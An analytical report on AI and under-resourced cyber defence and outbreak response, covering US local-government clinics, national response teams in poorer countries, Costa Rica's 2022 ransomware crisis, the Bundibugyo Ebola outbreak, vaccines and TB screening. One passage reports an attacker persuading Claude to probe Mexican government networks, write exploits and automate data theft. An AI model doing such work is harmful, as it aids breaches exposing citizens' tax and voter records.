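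A town that leaves the service because it cannot pay the fee stops receiving warnings about attacks elsewhere and no longer reports attacks on itself. This makes the service slightly less useful to the towns that stay. Nobody has measured how many successful attacks have resulted from the change.

CISA still offers local governments free scans of their internet-facing machines for known flaws. It has said organisations typically reduce their exposure by 40% in the first year. That figure refers to weaknesses visible from the internet, and because there is no comparison group, it may include flaws the organisations would have fixed anyway. A scan also helps only if the town has someone to fix the flaws.

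Money for that has come partly from a federal grant programme that provided $1 billion to state and local projects over about four years. Split equally among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, that would have been less than $3,000 each per year. States often spend the money on shared services instead, which makes more sense when each share would be so small. In May 2026 Congress was considering whether to renew the programme.

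That month, Axios reported that 47% of state security chiefs were not confident they could fend off AI-enabled attacks. Officials from more than a dozen states had asked AI companies to include them in projects testing new models. But some state and local bodies were in no hurry to get the restricted models, because they did not have the staff to fix what the models would find. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that adding AI to bad security produces "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve".

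### Students, volunteers and shared centres

Universities supply some of the missing staff through cybersecurity clinics, where supervised students help local organisations for free. The students assess risks, write policies, plan responses to attacks and train staff. The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics has grown to 60 clinics in eight countries and trained more than 3,700 students in five years, according to Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026).

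Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) reports that clinics helped more than 900 organisations over five years. Claremont Graduate University (2026) reports 713 in 2025 alone, nearly half of them in critical sectors such as healthcare, utilities and local government. Either the clinics helped almost four-fifths of these organisations in one year, or their members count clients differently.

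At 713 organisations a year, the clinics would need almost 20 years to visit each of the 14,000 American school districts once. The *Open letter to prioritize community cybersecurity* (2024) also counts 312,000 non-profits and 33.2 million small businesses in the United States. The clinics' totals include only the number of organisations helped, not whether those organisations had fewer break-ins or whether anyone kept following the students' plans after the term ended. Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* recommends that volunteers help each organisation find permanent support, such as a managed service, before leaving.

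Grace Menna of the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in a 2026 guidebook that a university cybersecurity clinic is worth $12,000 to $150,000 a year, according to Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities*. She values a state "cyber corps", a group of professionals who volunteer to prevent and respond to attacks, at $1.4 million to $7.5 million. Her estimate for regional security operations centres, where professionals and students monitor many public bodies at once, is $1.1 million to $2.6 million.

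These estimates of economic value depend on the prices the researchers and the programmes put on each service. One corps reported that a yearly budget of $1.15 million had produced services worth $20.1 million over four years. StateScoop's *State cyber organizations provide good ROI, UC Berkeley researchers find* gives the return as 747%. But four years at that budget would cost $4.6 million, making the return about 337%, unless the corps spent much less in its early years. Either return would be excellent if the services were worth $20.1 million to the towns that received them.

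Cleaveland, who directs the Berkeley centre that published the guidebook, argues that community organisations need people more than they need free tools. She chairs the clinics' consortium, so she has a stake in that conclusion. Her best evidence is the study of coached water utilities. An earlier report by her centre and the CyberPeace Institute, a charity, went further, proposing that small organisations share responsibility for their security with "other, more capable actors", according to CyberScoop.

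Cleaveland's plan would give that responsibility partly to shared centres, which would provide lasting support below the market price. The centres would get early access to defensive models from AI companies and send staff to the organisations they serve. This would suit the clinic better than having its own model, because one trained team could use the model for hundreds of clients and then help them fix what it found. The centres would need steady funding, and, as with any managed provider, a single breach could expose all their clients. StateScoop lists regional centres in only five states: Arizona, Louisiana, Oregon, South Carolina and Texas.

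## Cyber defence in poorer countries

A national government faces the same shortages as the clinic, but across hundreds of offices. It also has duties that no clinic or bank can take over, such as warning the whole country about an attack or ordering a power company to repair its systems. AI tools can help with this work, but only if the government already has some basics in place.

### What a government needs before AI can help

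If an AI model finds a serious flaw in the program that a country's customs service uses to clear imports, a national computer incident response team is responsible for receiving the report in most countries. The team collects warnings, passes them to whoever runs the affected system and helps during attacks.

The team then needs an inventory of systems to know which offices run the program and what would stop working if they switched it off. Many governments are far from having one. According to the World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, fewer than half of developing countries have even defined which sectors count as critical infrastructure.

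It also needs the legal power to make another ministry disconnect a system or a private company disclose a break-in. India gives organisations six hours to report a major incident, while the European Union allows 72 hours for a data breach. Strict deadlines produce many reports, which need staff to read them. The World Bank cites a 2023 survey in which 78% of the non-military government sector worldwide was short of security staff. India's shortage of security workers grew by 40% in a year, and governments in developing countries struggle to match private salaries.

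Finally, the company that wrote the customs program has to fix it. A small country may be one of its least important customers, so the government could know exactly where the flaw is and still be unable to get it fixed. Nather described the same lack of influence in organisations below the security poverty line. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* reports a talk by its chief economist for infrastructure, Stéphane Straub, who said that security companies in emerging economies face little competition. Prices are therefore higher, quality is lower and suppliers have little reason to adapt their products to local needs.

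### What the ITU index measures

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, scored 194 countries out of 100 for its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), with up to 20 points each for laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation. Governments answer "yes", "partly" or "no" to a long list of questions and supply evidence, which ITU checks. If a government does not reply, ITU uses public information.

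The average score was 65.7, up 27% since 2020, and nine African countries had adopted their first national cybersecurity strategy. But national response teams were still much more common in rich countries. 89% of high-income countries had one, compared with 70% of upper-middle-income, 67% of lower-middle-income and 46% of low-income countries.

These scores measure countries' commitments, not their resistance to attack. ITU states that it does not measure the quality of what countries do, so a team that answers reports within an hour may earn no more points than one that takes a month. Good marks in one area can also make up for a gap in another. A country with no marks for technical measures but full marks for everything else would score 80, which would place it in "establishing", the third of ITU's five tiers.

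ITU also cites measurements of what internet providers have installed, including DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that it has received a website's genuine address. Adoption was low even in Europe, at about 11% of providers, but in Africa it was only 0.4%.

The index uses data from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show how well governments have coped since AI models became good at finding flaws. ITU was still preparing the next edition in 2026.

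### One dollar and thirty dollars

Articles on this subject often say that cybersecurity spending is about $1 per person in India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. Emaojo's *AI-driven cyberattacks are accelerating*, for example, attributes the comparison to a World Bank study. The study, *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, gives these figures for government budgets only. The World Bank's blog left out the word "government" when it summarised the study, which made the figures look like each country's total spending.

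The book's table compares countries' budgets per person. A note lists the budgets used, but two of them do not fit the comparison. The note does not state the American amount, which is the approximate federal budget for civilian agencies.

| Country | Government budget | Per person per year | Figure usually repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $10 billion in 2022 | About $30 | $30 |
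| Canada | $875 million over five years, with $238 million a year ongoing | $4 to $6 | $30 |
| India | $48 million for projects in 2023–24 | About 3 cents | $1 |

The Canadian sums seem to cover only new measures, and the Indian sum only certain projects, so both governments probably spent more than this. The comparison is too rough for an exact ratio, but on these figures the difference between the United States and India would be nearly 900 to one instead of 30 to one. Indian engineers cost less than American ones, but not by enough to account for a gap that large.

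The book also compares cybersecurity spending by companies and governments together. North America spends 16 times as much as all of Latin America and the Caribbean. (The blog and Emaojo both give this figure for the United States alone.) Because Latin America has more people, North America spends about 28 times as much per person. Relative to the size of their economies, the difference is closer to four times. Most of the gap is therefore due to Latin America being poorer, and only part of it to the region giving security a lower priority.

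### Recorded incidents and public confidence

No country publishes a full list of the attacks on it, so World Bank researchers used AI to search millions of news articles in 98 languages. They found over 30,000 incidents and combined them with a University of Maryland database. Vergara Cobos (2024) reports that disclosed incidents grew by an average of 21% a year from 2014 to 2023. Growth was fastest in upper-middle-income countries, at 37% a year, compared with 17% in lower-middle-income countries.

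Developing countries accounted for about 30% of these incidents, although they have more than four-fifths of the world's people. Attackers may have targeted them less because they had less to steal or fewer systems online. The share may also be low because journalists can report only the attacks they hear about, and the World Bank estimates that more than 40% of incidents go unreported.

Money was the main recorded motive in 80% of incidents in high-income countries but only 41% in developing ones, where protest and political espionage were far more common. A target's poverty is less likely to deter attackers with those motives. However, the true share of attacks made for money in developing countries is probably higher than 41%. Many of these countries do not require companies to disclose attacks, so a ransom paid quietly is more likely to go unrecorded than a visible attack, such as one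 that takes down a ministry's website.

The database offers some evidence that ITU's scores matter. Between 2014 and 2023, the average yearly number of disclosed incidents more than tripled in countries that started with low scores and doubled in those that started with high ones. But countries with low scores may also have been going online faster, which would have produced more incidents whatever their governments did. Vergara Cobos estimates that a developing country could raise its income per person by about 1.5% by cutting its major disclosed incidents from around 50 in a decade to around seven, but countries with few incidents may have higher incomes because they are better governed.

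The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, compares regions by how well prepared people thought their country was for a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The results, which the review presents as perceptions, come from a 2025 World Economic Forum survey with 409 respondents in 57 countries, or about seven per country.

In the World Economic Forum's larger 2026 survey, 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident in their country's preparedness, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Yet half of the organisations in the Middle East and North Africa said they lacked critical people and skills. The region includes rich Gulf states, so its average may be a poor guide to Yemen or Sudan. Reported skills shortages were most common in sub-Saharan Africa (70% of organisations) and in Latin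 America and the Caribbean (69%), compared with 35% in North America.

### Costa Rica, 2022

Latin Americans had a recent reason to doubt their governments after a Russian-speaking ransomware gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022, stole data and encrypted its systems. The ministry shut down its online tax and customs services, so importers and exporters had to go back to paper forms, and goods piled up at the ports. The government refused to pay the $10 million Conti demanded, and the attack spread to other public bodies.

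A new president, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day, which let agencies spend money and hire help without the usual procedures. It was the first national emergency any country had declared because of a cyberattack. Conti doubled its ransom demand and urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government.

On 31 May another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Staff switched off the digital health records to stop the attack from spreading, and tens of thousands of patients had their appointments postponed. According to Vergara Cobos' book, the attacks affected more than 20 agencies and caused nearly two months of disruption.

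The book estimates the cost at 2.4% of Costa Rica's yearly economic output, or roughly $1.7 billion, which is over $300 per person. A later World Bank article gives the losses as "up to" 2.4%, so it is safer to treat the figure as an upper limit. Even a quarter of $1.7 billion would have paid for many years of ordinary precautions.

Spain sent software that stops ransomware from running, and specialists from the United States, Israel and Microsoft also helped. The American government offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. In 2023, after the damage was done, it promised Costa Rica $25 million, about $5 per person, for cyber defence, including a centre to monitor government networks. The World Bank has since trained Costa Rican officials.

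These changes did not end the attacks. In November 2024 ransomware hit Recope, Costa Rica's state fuel company. Staff processed sales by hand and fuel deliveries continued, whereas the customs service had struggled to keep running in 2022. Costa Rica still needed foreign specialists, and American experts flew in to help.

Costa Rica was also richer than most developing countries, and it had American and Spanish allies willing to send help. A poorer country with fewer allies might have waited longer for help.

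### Whether AI mattered in more recent attacks

The attacks on Costa Rica in 2022 came before criminals had useful AI models. It is harder to tell whether AI played a part in later attacks. In April 2025 hackers published personal and financial details of nearly two million people, taken from Morocco's social security fund. They presented the leak as retaliation in Morocco's long dispute with Algeria. Nobody has published evidence that they used AI, and hackers were stealing databases of this size long before AI could have helped them.

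The evidence is much better for a series of attacks on Mexico, an upper-middle-income country, that began in December 2025. The Israeli security company Gambit Security found records of an attacker's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to Gambit, the attacker wrote in Spanish and persuaded the model to look for flaws in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate data theft. Gambit said the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

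Some of the Mexican bodies that Gambit named denied any break-in, and Gambit sells security products, so the amount stolen is less certain than the use of AI. The conversations suggest that the model did work that would otherwise have needed several skilled people, but they cannot show whether the attacker would have failed without it. A good human team could probably have found any flaws in the networks that a general-purpose model could find, but a team costs more and might have chosen a richer target.

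### Newer systems and cheaper expertise

Some people expect poorer countries to catch up quickly because they have less old equipment to replace. A ministry that has always used paper can start with a cloud service whose supplier installs the patches, while a European ministry may have to keep a 30-year-old program running. ITU found many countries that were active on cybersecurity even though relatively few people there were online. It considers them well placed to build a safe internet as more people come online.

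Ukraine, then a lower-middle-income country, showed how quickly such a move can happen. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, its parliament changed the law so that ministries could store data in clouds abroad. Microsoft and Amazon helped move the data within weeks, largely free of charge. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, but copies of the data were already safe abroad. But Ukraine had unusual advantages in its skilled engineers and years of experience with Russian cyberattacks, and few other governments could expect so much free help.

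Going online quickly can also create new targets. Vergara Cobos links the rise in attacks in Latin America to the growth of online shopping, internet-connected devices and digital government services during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Costa Rica's customs service suffered so badly partly because it had moved its work online and had no good substitute for the online systems.

AI could also ease the shortage of security experts. The World Bank expects language models to take over some of the most tedious security work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI could convert old, insecure programs into safer code. A country whose customs software was written by people who have since retired might benefit more from this than from another monitoring tool, though someone would have to test the new version before the ports relied on it.

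The main objection is that both the clouds and the models belong to foreign companies. According to the World Bank, five firms, four American and one Israeli, had almost 30% of the world cybersecurity market. The World Economic Forum reports that Copenhagen and some German federal agencies have begun moving to clouds under European or local control. Denmark and Germany can afford this, but a low-income country may have to choose between a foreign cloud and an insecure server in a ministry. The cloud is probably safer on most days, even though a foreign government could cut off access, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Chatham House also warns that building data centres is only weakly linked to better cyber defence.

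AI companies may also overlook software that only one country uses, unlike DHIS2, which many health ministries share. Cybersecurity research has a similar bias. Vergara Cobos writes that 90% of it concerns only the United States.

Language may be a smaller problem than it was, judging by the password searches that Carlini and colleagues ran in several languages. This could help defenders who do not work in English, but it could also help criminals. The World Economic Forum reports that gangs that once concentrated on widely spoken languages can now write convincing messages for people they used to ignore. Hundreds of smaller languages have far less text for models to learn from, so defenders should test a tool in the local language before relying on it.

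### Aid, training and shared teams

Foreign aid has paid for many of the basics of government cyber defence. The World Bank's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Developing Countries* counts 64 countries that the Bank supported between 2014 and 2024. The Bank helped set up national response teams in Bhutan and Ghana and a government team in Bangladesh, which it calls "instrumental" in detecting and responding to incidents.

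The World Bank is judging its own project in Bangladesh, and an incident there in 2023 was less encouraging than its assessment. A researcher found that a Bangladeshi government website was exposing the personal details of millions of citizens and reported it to the government's response team, but the data was still online ten days later.

Training has the same evidence problem. In 2023, 140 countries took part in ITU's regional exercises, where teams practise responding to a simulated attack, but participation figures do not measure whether they respond better to a real one. ITU lists how to evaluate such work in the short term as a question for further research, and says it lacks data on the effects of public awareness campaigns.

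Joint police operations have produced more concrete results. In 2025 Interpol coordinated an operation by 18 African countries and Britain against ransomware, online scams and fraudulent business emails. It led to 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million, according to the World Economic Forum. The amount recovered is twice the Indian budget in the table. Arrests may deter criminals who work in those countries, but they do little to stop gangs in Russia and do not fix vulnerable software.

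Britain's foreign ministry funded the projects behind that operation, and Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its main aid agency that July. No public figures show how much of the lost money would have gone to cyber defence. But a response team has to be paid every year, so a country that started one with a grant could lose the team when the grant ends.

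Sharing response teams would make the remaining money go further. Some countries already do this for their banks, and ITU suggests regional teams for small states that cannot afford one for each industry. At the World Bank meeting where Straub spoke, officials from Brazil's telecoms regulator and a Caribbean digital project also proposed pooling staff and equipment.

If each round-the-clock post takes five employees, six island states would need thirty people to monitor their systems separately. A shared team could start with five and use AI to sort the warnings from all six states. The team could not order a ministry to disconnect a system, so each government would still need an official with that power who can be reached at night.

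## Detecting outbreaks and supplying vaccines in poorer countries

Protection against an epidemic, like a software patch, depends on the work of many people. A health worker takes a sample from a patient, a laboratory identifies the germ, and officials warn other hospitals and countries. Scientists then design a vaccine and test it on volunteers, factories make it, somebody pays for it, and nurses inject it. AI can speed up some of these steps far more than others.

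The Democratic Republic of the Congo has faced the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record since May 2026. By 29 November, it had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

### A test for the wrong virus

Several related viruses cause Ebola. The Zaire virus caused most past outbreaks, but a rarer relative called Bundibugyo caused this one. Laboratory staff tested the first samples on 30 April with GeneXpert, a machine that automatically tests for particular pieces of viral genetic material. Its Ebola test detects only the Zaire virus. Michigan Public (2026) reports that those samples were negative, as were more samples a couple of weeks later.

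The national laboratory in Kinshasa could identify Bundibugyo, but the samples had to travel about 3,000 km to get there. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory then needed only 16 hours to identify the virus by sequencing (reading its genetic code). It got the result on 14 May, two weeks after the first negative test. Even if AI had eliminated those 16 hours, it would have shortened the two-week delay by less than 5%. A broader test in the east of the country could have eliminated most of the delay.

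The virus had also been spreading long before anyone took a sample. The World Health Organization (WHO) concluded from the virus's genomes that the outbreak began about three months before the DRC declared it, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). Early Ebola looks much like malaria, and armed conflict had driven many people in the region from their homes. Some patients may never have reached a clinic that would think to test for anything but malaria.

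Global Issues' *100 days of Ebola and the race to stop the spread* (2026) reports that by August the DRC had 19 laboratories that could detect the virus, up from one. It also reports that contact tracers, who look for people a patient may have infected, had raised their coverage from 9% in the first week to 84%. But Akande and colleagues note that reliable tests were still available only in hospitals and laboratories, not in the places where patients first seek help.

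Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, both small, so companies had little reason to make a test or vaccine for it. Akande and colleagues checked a database of 94 products under development against this family of viruses and found none specifically for Bundibugyo. Rarely used software is neglected for much the same reason.

Uganda, also a poor country, stopped the same virus after 20 confirmed cases. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) credits the health authorities' fast response. They also had an easier task, because they did not have to deal with months of hidden spread. They detected their first case, a traveller from the DRC, at about the time the laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus.

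### Searching the news for outbreaks

News reports can reveal an outbreak before a laboratory does. WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system (EIOS) gathers articles and other public reports, removes duplicates and sorts the rest so analysts can look for anything unusual. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. Version 2.0, launched in October 2025, has more AI features. The Borgen Project describes a search tool that recognises meaning as well as exact words, and another that transcribes radio broadcasts.

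Software can do much of the sorting of reports of possible outbreaks, but somebody usually has to call a local health office to find out whether a rumour is true. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, screens over two million pieces of information a year. In 2024 it found 1,418 possible warnings, about one for every 1,400 items, according to PAHO's *Epidemic Intelligence*. It monitored and reported 150 events that year and confirmed 92 of them as acute public health events.

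PAHO trained 17 countries to use EIOS between 2019 and 2023. In those that went on to use it, the share of events first detected and reported by national authorities rose from 68% to 85% within a year (PAHO, 2025). Frequent users also cut their reporting time from 14 days to 11. Each country decided how much to use the system, and better-staffed health ministries probably used it more, so EIOS may not account for all of the improvement. The figures also predate version 2.0 of EIOS.

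A stricter test was less encouraging. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2022) compared EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, with official flu records from 24 countries. The systems had information on 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%) but could have given early warning of only 22 (9%). Flu is hard to detect from news reports because journalists may ignore an ordinary flu season. But the systems' performance also depended on how many reports they gathered from a country, which puts countries with few online news outlets at a disadvantage.

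Nigeria's outbreak detection system searched websites and social media. Officials said it had caught several large outbreaks, including one of monkeypox, earlier than routine reporting. But it searched only in English, which about 53% of Nigerians speak, and could not follow radio, television or printed newspapers, according to *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018*. Automatic translation and radio transcription could help fill these gaps, as long as a local station mentions the illness and the software can process the station's language.

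In March and April 2026, in the weeks before the Bundibugyo outbreak, a Boston University network called BEACON, which uses AI to look for signs of outbreaks, reported four unexplained illnesses resembling Ebola in the DRC, Burundi and South Sudan. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) write in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* that most of the first tests were negative and that nobody published a confirmed cause for any of the four. They do not claim that these illnesses were part of the Bundibugyo outbreak, but they think health authorities should investigate them further, which takes field teams and better tests rather than more warnings.

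### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

The cluster of illnesses in Burundi affected 35 people and killed five. Tests for more than 200 germs found nothing, so officials sent samples to the DRC for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for a particular germ. The results were not yet available when Bhadelia and colleagues wrote their article.

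In metagenomic sequencing, technicians extract the genetic material from blood or another sample, and a machine reads millions of short pieces of it. Software discards the pieces that match human DNA and compares the rest with known viruses, bacteria and parasites. If a piece has no close match, AI can help by recognising that it resembles a particular family of viruses.

A similar method helped scientists identify Bundibugyo virus when it first appeared in Uganda in 2007. Tests for the Ebola viruses known at the time were negative, but broader tests showed that patients had some kind of Ebola. Scientists then sequenced random pieces of genetic material from a patient's blood and recovered more than 70% of the new virus's genome, according to *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses*. They used this partial genome to develop a test specific to the virus.

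The main difficulty is that nearly all the genetic material in a sample usually comes from the patient. If one piece in a million comes from a virus, reading ten million pieces will turn up about ten from the virus, while reading 100,000 will probably turn up none. Reading more pieces costs more.

Some of the best long-term evidence comes from a wealthy setting, the University of California, San Francisco. Benoit and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 on seven years of metagenomic tests of spinal fluid there. The test detected 63% of infections and was negative for more than 99% of samples without one. It was the only test to find the cause in 48 of 220 infections. Doctors can therefore trust most positive results, but they can't rule out an infection from a negative one.

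Metagenomic sequencing also requires chemicals, reliable electricity and trained staff, so few clinics could offer it. Akande and colleagues propose a three-level network. Clinics near an outbreak would have tests that cover many possible causes of the same symptoms, district laboratories would have more sensitive tests, and regional centres would do the sequencing. Samples would still have to be transported, but fewer would have to cross the country.

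### The goal of a vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the world to be able to produce a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In *From pandemic to preparedness*, CEPI's strategy director Lucera (2026) points out that the 100 days begin only once somebody has detected and identified the threat. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the virus had already been spreading for about three months by then.

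A vaccine usually exposes the immune system to an antigen, such as a protein from the surface of a virus. AI can predict the protein's shape and then suggest changes that would make the protein more stable or more like those of several strains at once. Scientists can then test a few promising designs instead of hundreds. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes antigens for H5N1 bird flu that are ready now, so that scientists could create a vaccine against a new strain within days.

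AI might also shorten the preparations for a trial. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes how CEPI and the health charity PATH have been studying whether AI can help write trial protocols, the detailed plans that regulators must approve. But volunteers' bodies still need time to respond to a vaccine, and researchers have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than others.

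Vaccine design was already quick before the latest AI tools. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours in 2020. For Bundibugyo, Moderna and the University of Oxford reused the technology behind their COVID-19 vaccines. The Serum Institute of India received the materials for Oxford's vaccine and made the first trial doses in two weeks. Volunteers got their first injections within 12 weeks, about half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) attributes this speed to technology, laboratories and partnerships already in place.

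Even so, nobody had an approved vaccine on day 100, which was 25 August. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that on 30 November, day 197, Oxford's vaccine entered a trial to test whether it prevents the disease. By then, the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses. The trial had been evaluating Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the Zaire virus, since October, and Moderna's vaccine was due to join after Oxford's.

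The trial offers vaccination to the contacts of confirmed patients, so it depends on contact tracing. In August, Lurie and Kelland warned in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that contact tracing and case reporting were too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign. CEPI, where both work, needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule.

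Treatments followed a similar pattern. Early in the outbreak, American researchers used AI to pick out nearly two dozen compounds that might work against Bundibugyo, according to Drug Target Review. But a treatment trial used two existing therapies, and enrolled 200 patients within 14 weeks. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) calls it the fastest trial of Ebola treatments. A new compound would first have needed months of laboratory and safety tests.

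CEPI says the 100-day goal must apply however an outbreak begins, which would include a deliberate attack. Defenders might have even less warning of what to test for in an attack than in a natural outbreak, so broad tests, sequencing and adaptable vaccine technology would be at least as useful.

### Faster design without faster delivery

The following invented example shows how AI could cut months from vaccine design without helping a poor country. In it, a rich country has already paid for doses and has freezers and staff ready. The poor country starts preparing when the outbreak begins and needs eight months to raise money, six to buy and install freezers, and four to train staff.

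| Months after the outbreak begins | Slow design | Fast design |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists finish the design | 4 | 1 |
| Trials and approval end | 10 | 7 |
| First doses leave the factory | 12 | 9 |
| Rich country starts vaccinating | 12 | 9 |
| Poor country has money, freezers and staff | 18 | 18 |
| Poor country starts vaccinating | 18 | 18 |

Fast vaccine design lets the rich country start vaccinating three months sooner but saves the poor country no time, so the gap between them grows from six months to nine. If a donor paid for the freezers before the outbreak, the poor country could finish its preparations in 12 months and start vaccinating six months earlier, even with slow design.

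The example leaves out competition for doses. If the factory can make ten million a month and rich countries have ordered the first 120 million, a poor country that is ready in month 12 will still wait another year.

### What happened with COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 was a test of whether fast vaccine design leads to fair supply. Britain gave its first dose of an approved vaccine on 8 December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, ran a scheme called COVAX with CEPI and WHO to share doses around the world. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, 11 weeks after Britain's first dose.

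Most poorer countries waited much longer than rich ones for large vaccine supplies. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich countries had signed contracts early and received doses first. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports for much of 2021 during its own epidemic.

Poorer countries could not always use the extra doses they were offered. Many donated doses arrived shortly before they expired. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because they were close to expiry. A health ministry with few nurses and refrigerators cannot organise a national vaccination campaign in a few weeks. Pfizer's vaccine also needed storage at about −70°C, far colder than an ordinary clinic refrigerator.

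Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented and how many more they could have prevented. They fitted an epidemic model to each country's deaths and ran it again without vaccines. They then ran it as if countries had met vaccination targets that many of them missed.

COVID-19 vaccines prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year. In low-income countries, they would have prevented 45% more deaths than they did if every country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, and 111% more if every country had met WHO's target of 40%. Worldwide, about 600,000 people died because some countries did not reach 40%.

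These estimates are uncertain, because many low-income countries do not register most deaths and the researchers had to rely on other models to fill the gaps. The estimates also assume that countries could have given the extra doses, which some might have struggled to do. Even so, the results suggest that poorer countries benefited from fast design. A vaccine that took another year to design would have saved nobody in 2021, and about 7.4 million of the prevented deaths were in countries eligible for COVAX's subsidised doses, although that group includes India, which made its own vaccines.

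### Tuberculosis, where AI replaces a missing specialist

AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is the best counterexample to the pessimistic view. WHO estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill with the disease in 2024 and 1.23 million died, while health services diagnosed only about 8.3 million. Many of the countries with the most cases have very few radiologists to interpret X-rays. Software can score an X-ray for signs of tuberculosis within minutes, and some versions run without internet access on a laptop connected to a portable X-ray machine.

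WHO has recommended this software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. Patients with a high score still give a sample of phlegm for a more accurate laboratory test, often on GeneXpert, the machine also used to test for Ebola. WHO's targets for a screening tool are to flag at least 90% of people who have tuberculosis and clear at least 70% of those who don't.

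Suppose 20 of 1,000 people in a village have tuberculosis, and the software just meets both targets. It will flag 18 of the 20, along with 294 healthy people. The clinic then needs 312 laboratory tests instead of 1,000. At about $8 a test, that saves roughly $5,500, but the software misses two patients. The clinic would also have to pay for the software and the X-ray machine, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

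In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested five AI programs on X-rays of almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed three local radiologists, and two met WHO's targets. Any of them could have halved the number of laboratory tests while still catching 90% of cases. In a comparison of 12 programs in South Africa, published in 2024, the best were much more accurate than the worst. The programs generally performed worst on older people, people with HIV and those who had already had tuberculosis. A health ministry should therefore test a program on its own patients before choosing it.

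Accurate diagnosis helps patients only if they then get treatment. In a randomised trial in Malawi, published in 2021, MacPherson and colleagues assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an X-ray read by software. Within 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with five in usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day in the X-ray group and 11 days in usual care. The numbers are small, but the trial tracked what happened to patients, which studies of AI in health often do not.

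India has since used portable X-ray machines with AI on a far larger scale. In a campaign that began in December 2024, the government reported screening about 130 million people and finding about 719,000 with tuberculosis, including about 285,000 without symptoms. Finding people without symptoms is one of the main reasons to use X-rays, but the campaign also used other screening methods, so it is unclear from these totals how many cases the software found.

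For tuberculosis, unlike a new epidemic, clinics already have a laboratory test, effective drugs and national programmes to supply them, so AI can fill in for the specialist they lack. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the DRC lacked a suitable local test, an approved vaccine and enough contact tracers, and software could not replace any of these.

### Laboratories, factories and the aid cuts

WHO asks governments to score their own readiness for health emergencies each year, out of 100 in areas such as laboratories and surveillance. The average has recently been about 65 worldwide and around 50 in WHO's African region. Because the scores are self-reported and several countries with high scores coped badly with COVID-19, they are a better guide to what countries say they have than to how well it works. A country could score well for having a network of GeneXpert machines even if those machines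 could not detect Bundibugyo.

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) has helped spread sequencing across the continent. Seven African countries had sequencing equipment in their public health institutes in 2019, and more than 30 had it a few years later. The DRC was one of the better equipped, and its national laboratory identified Bundibugyo within a day. But the outbreak began on the other side of the country from the laboratory, so the next improvement would be to move samples faster or put better tests in the provinces.

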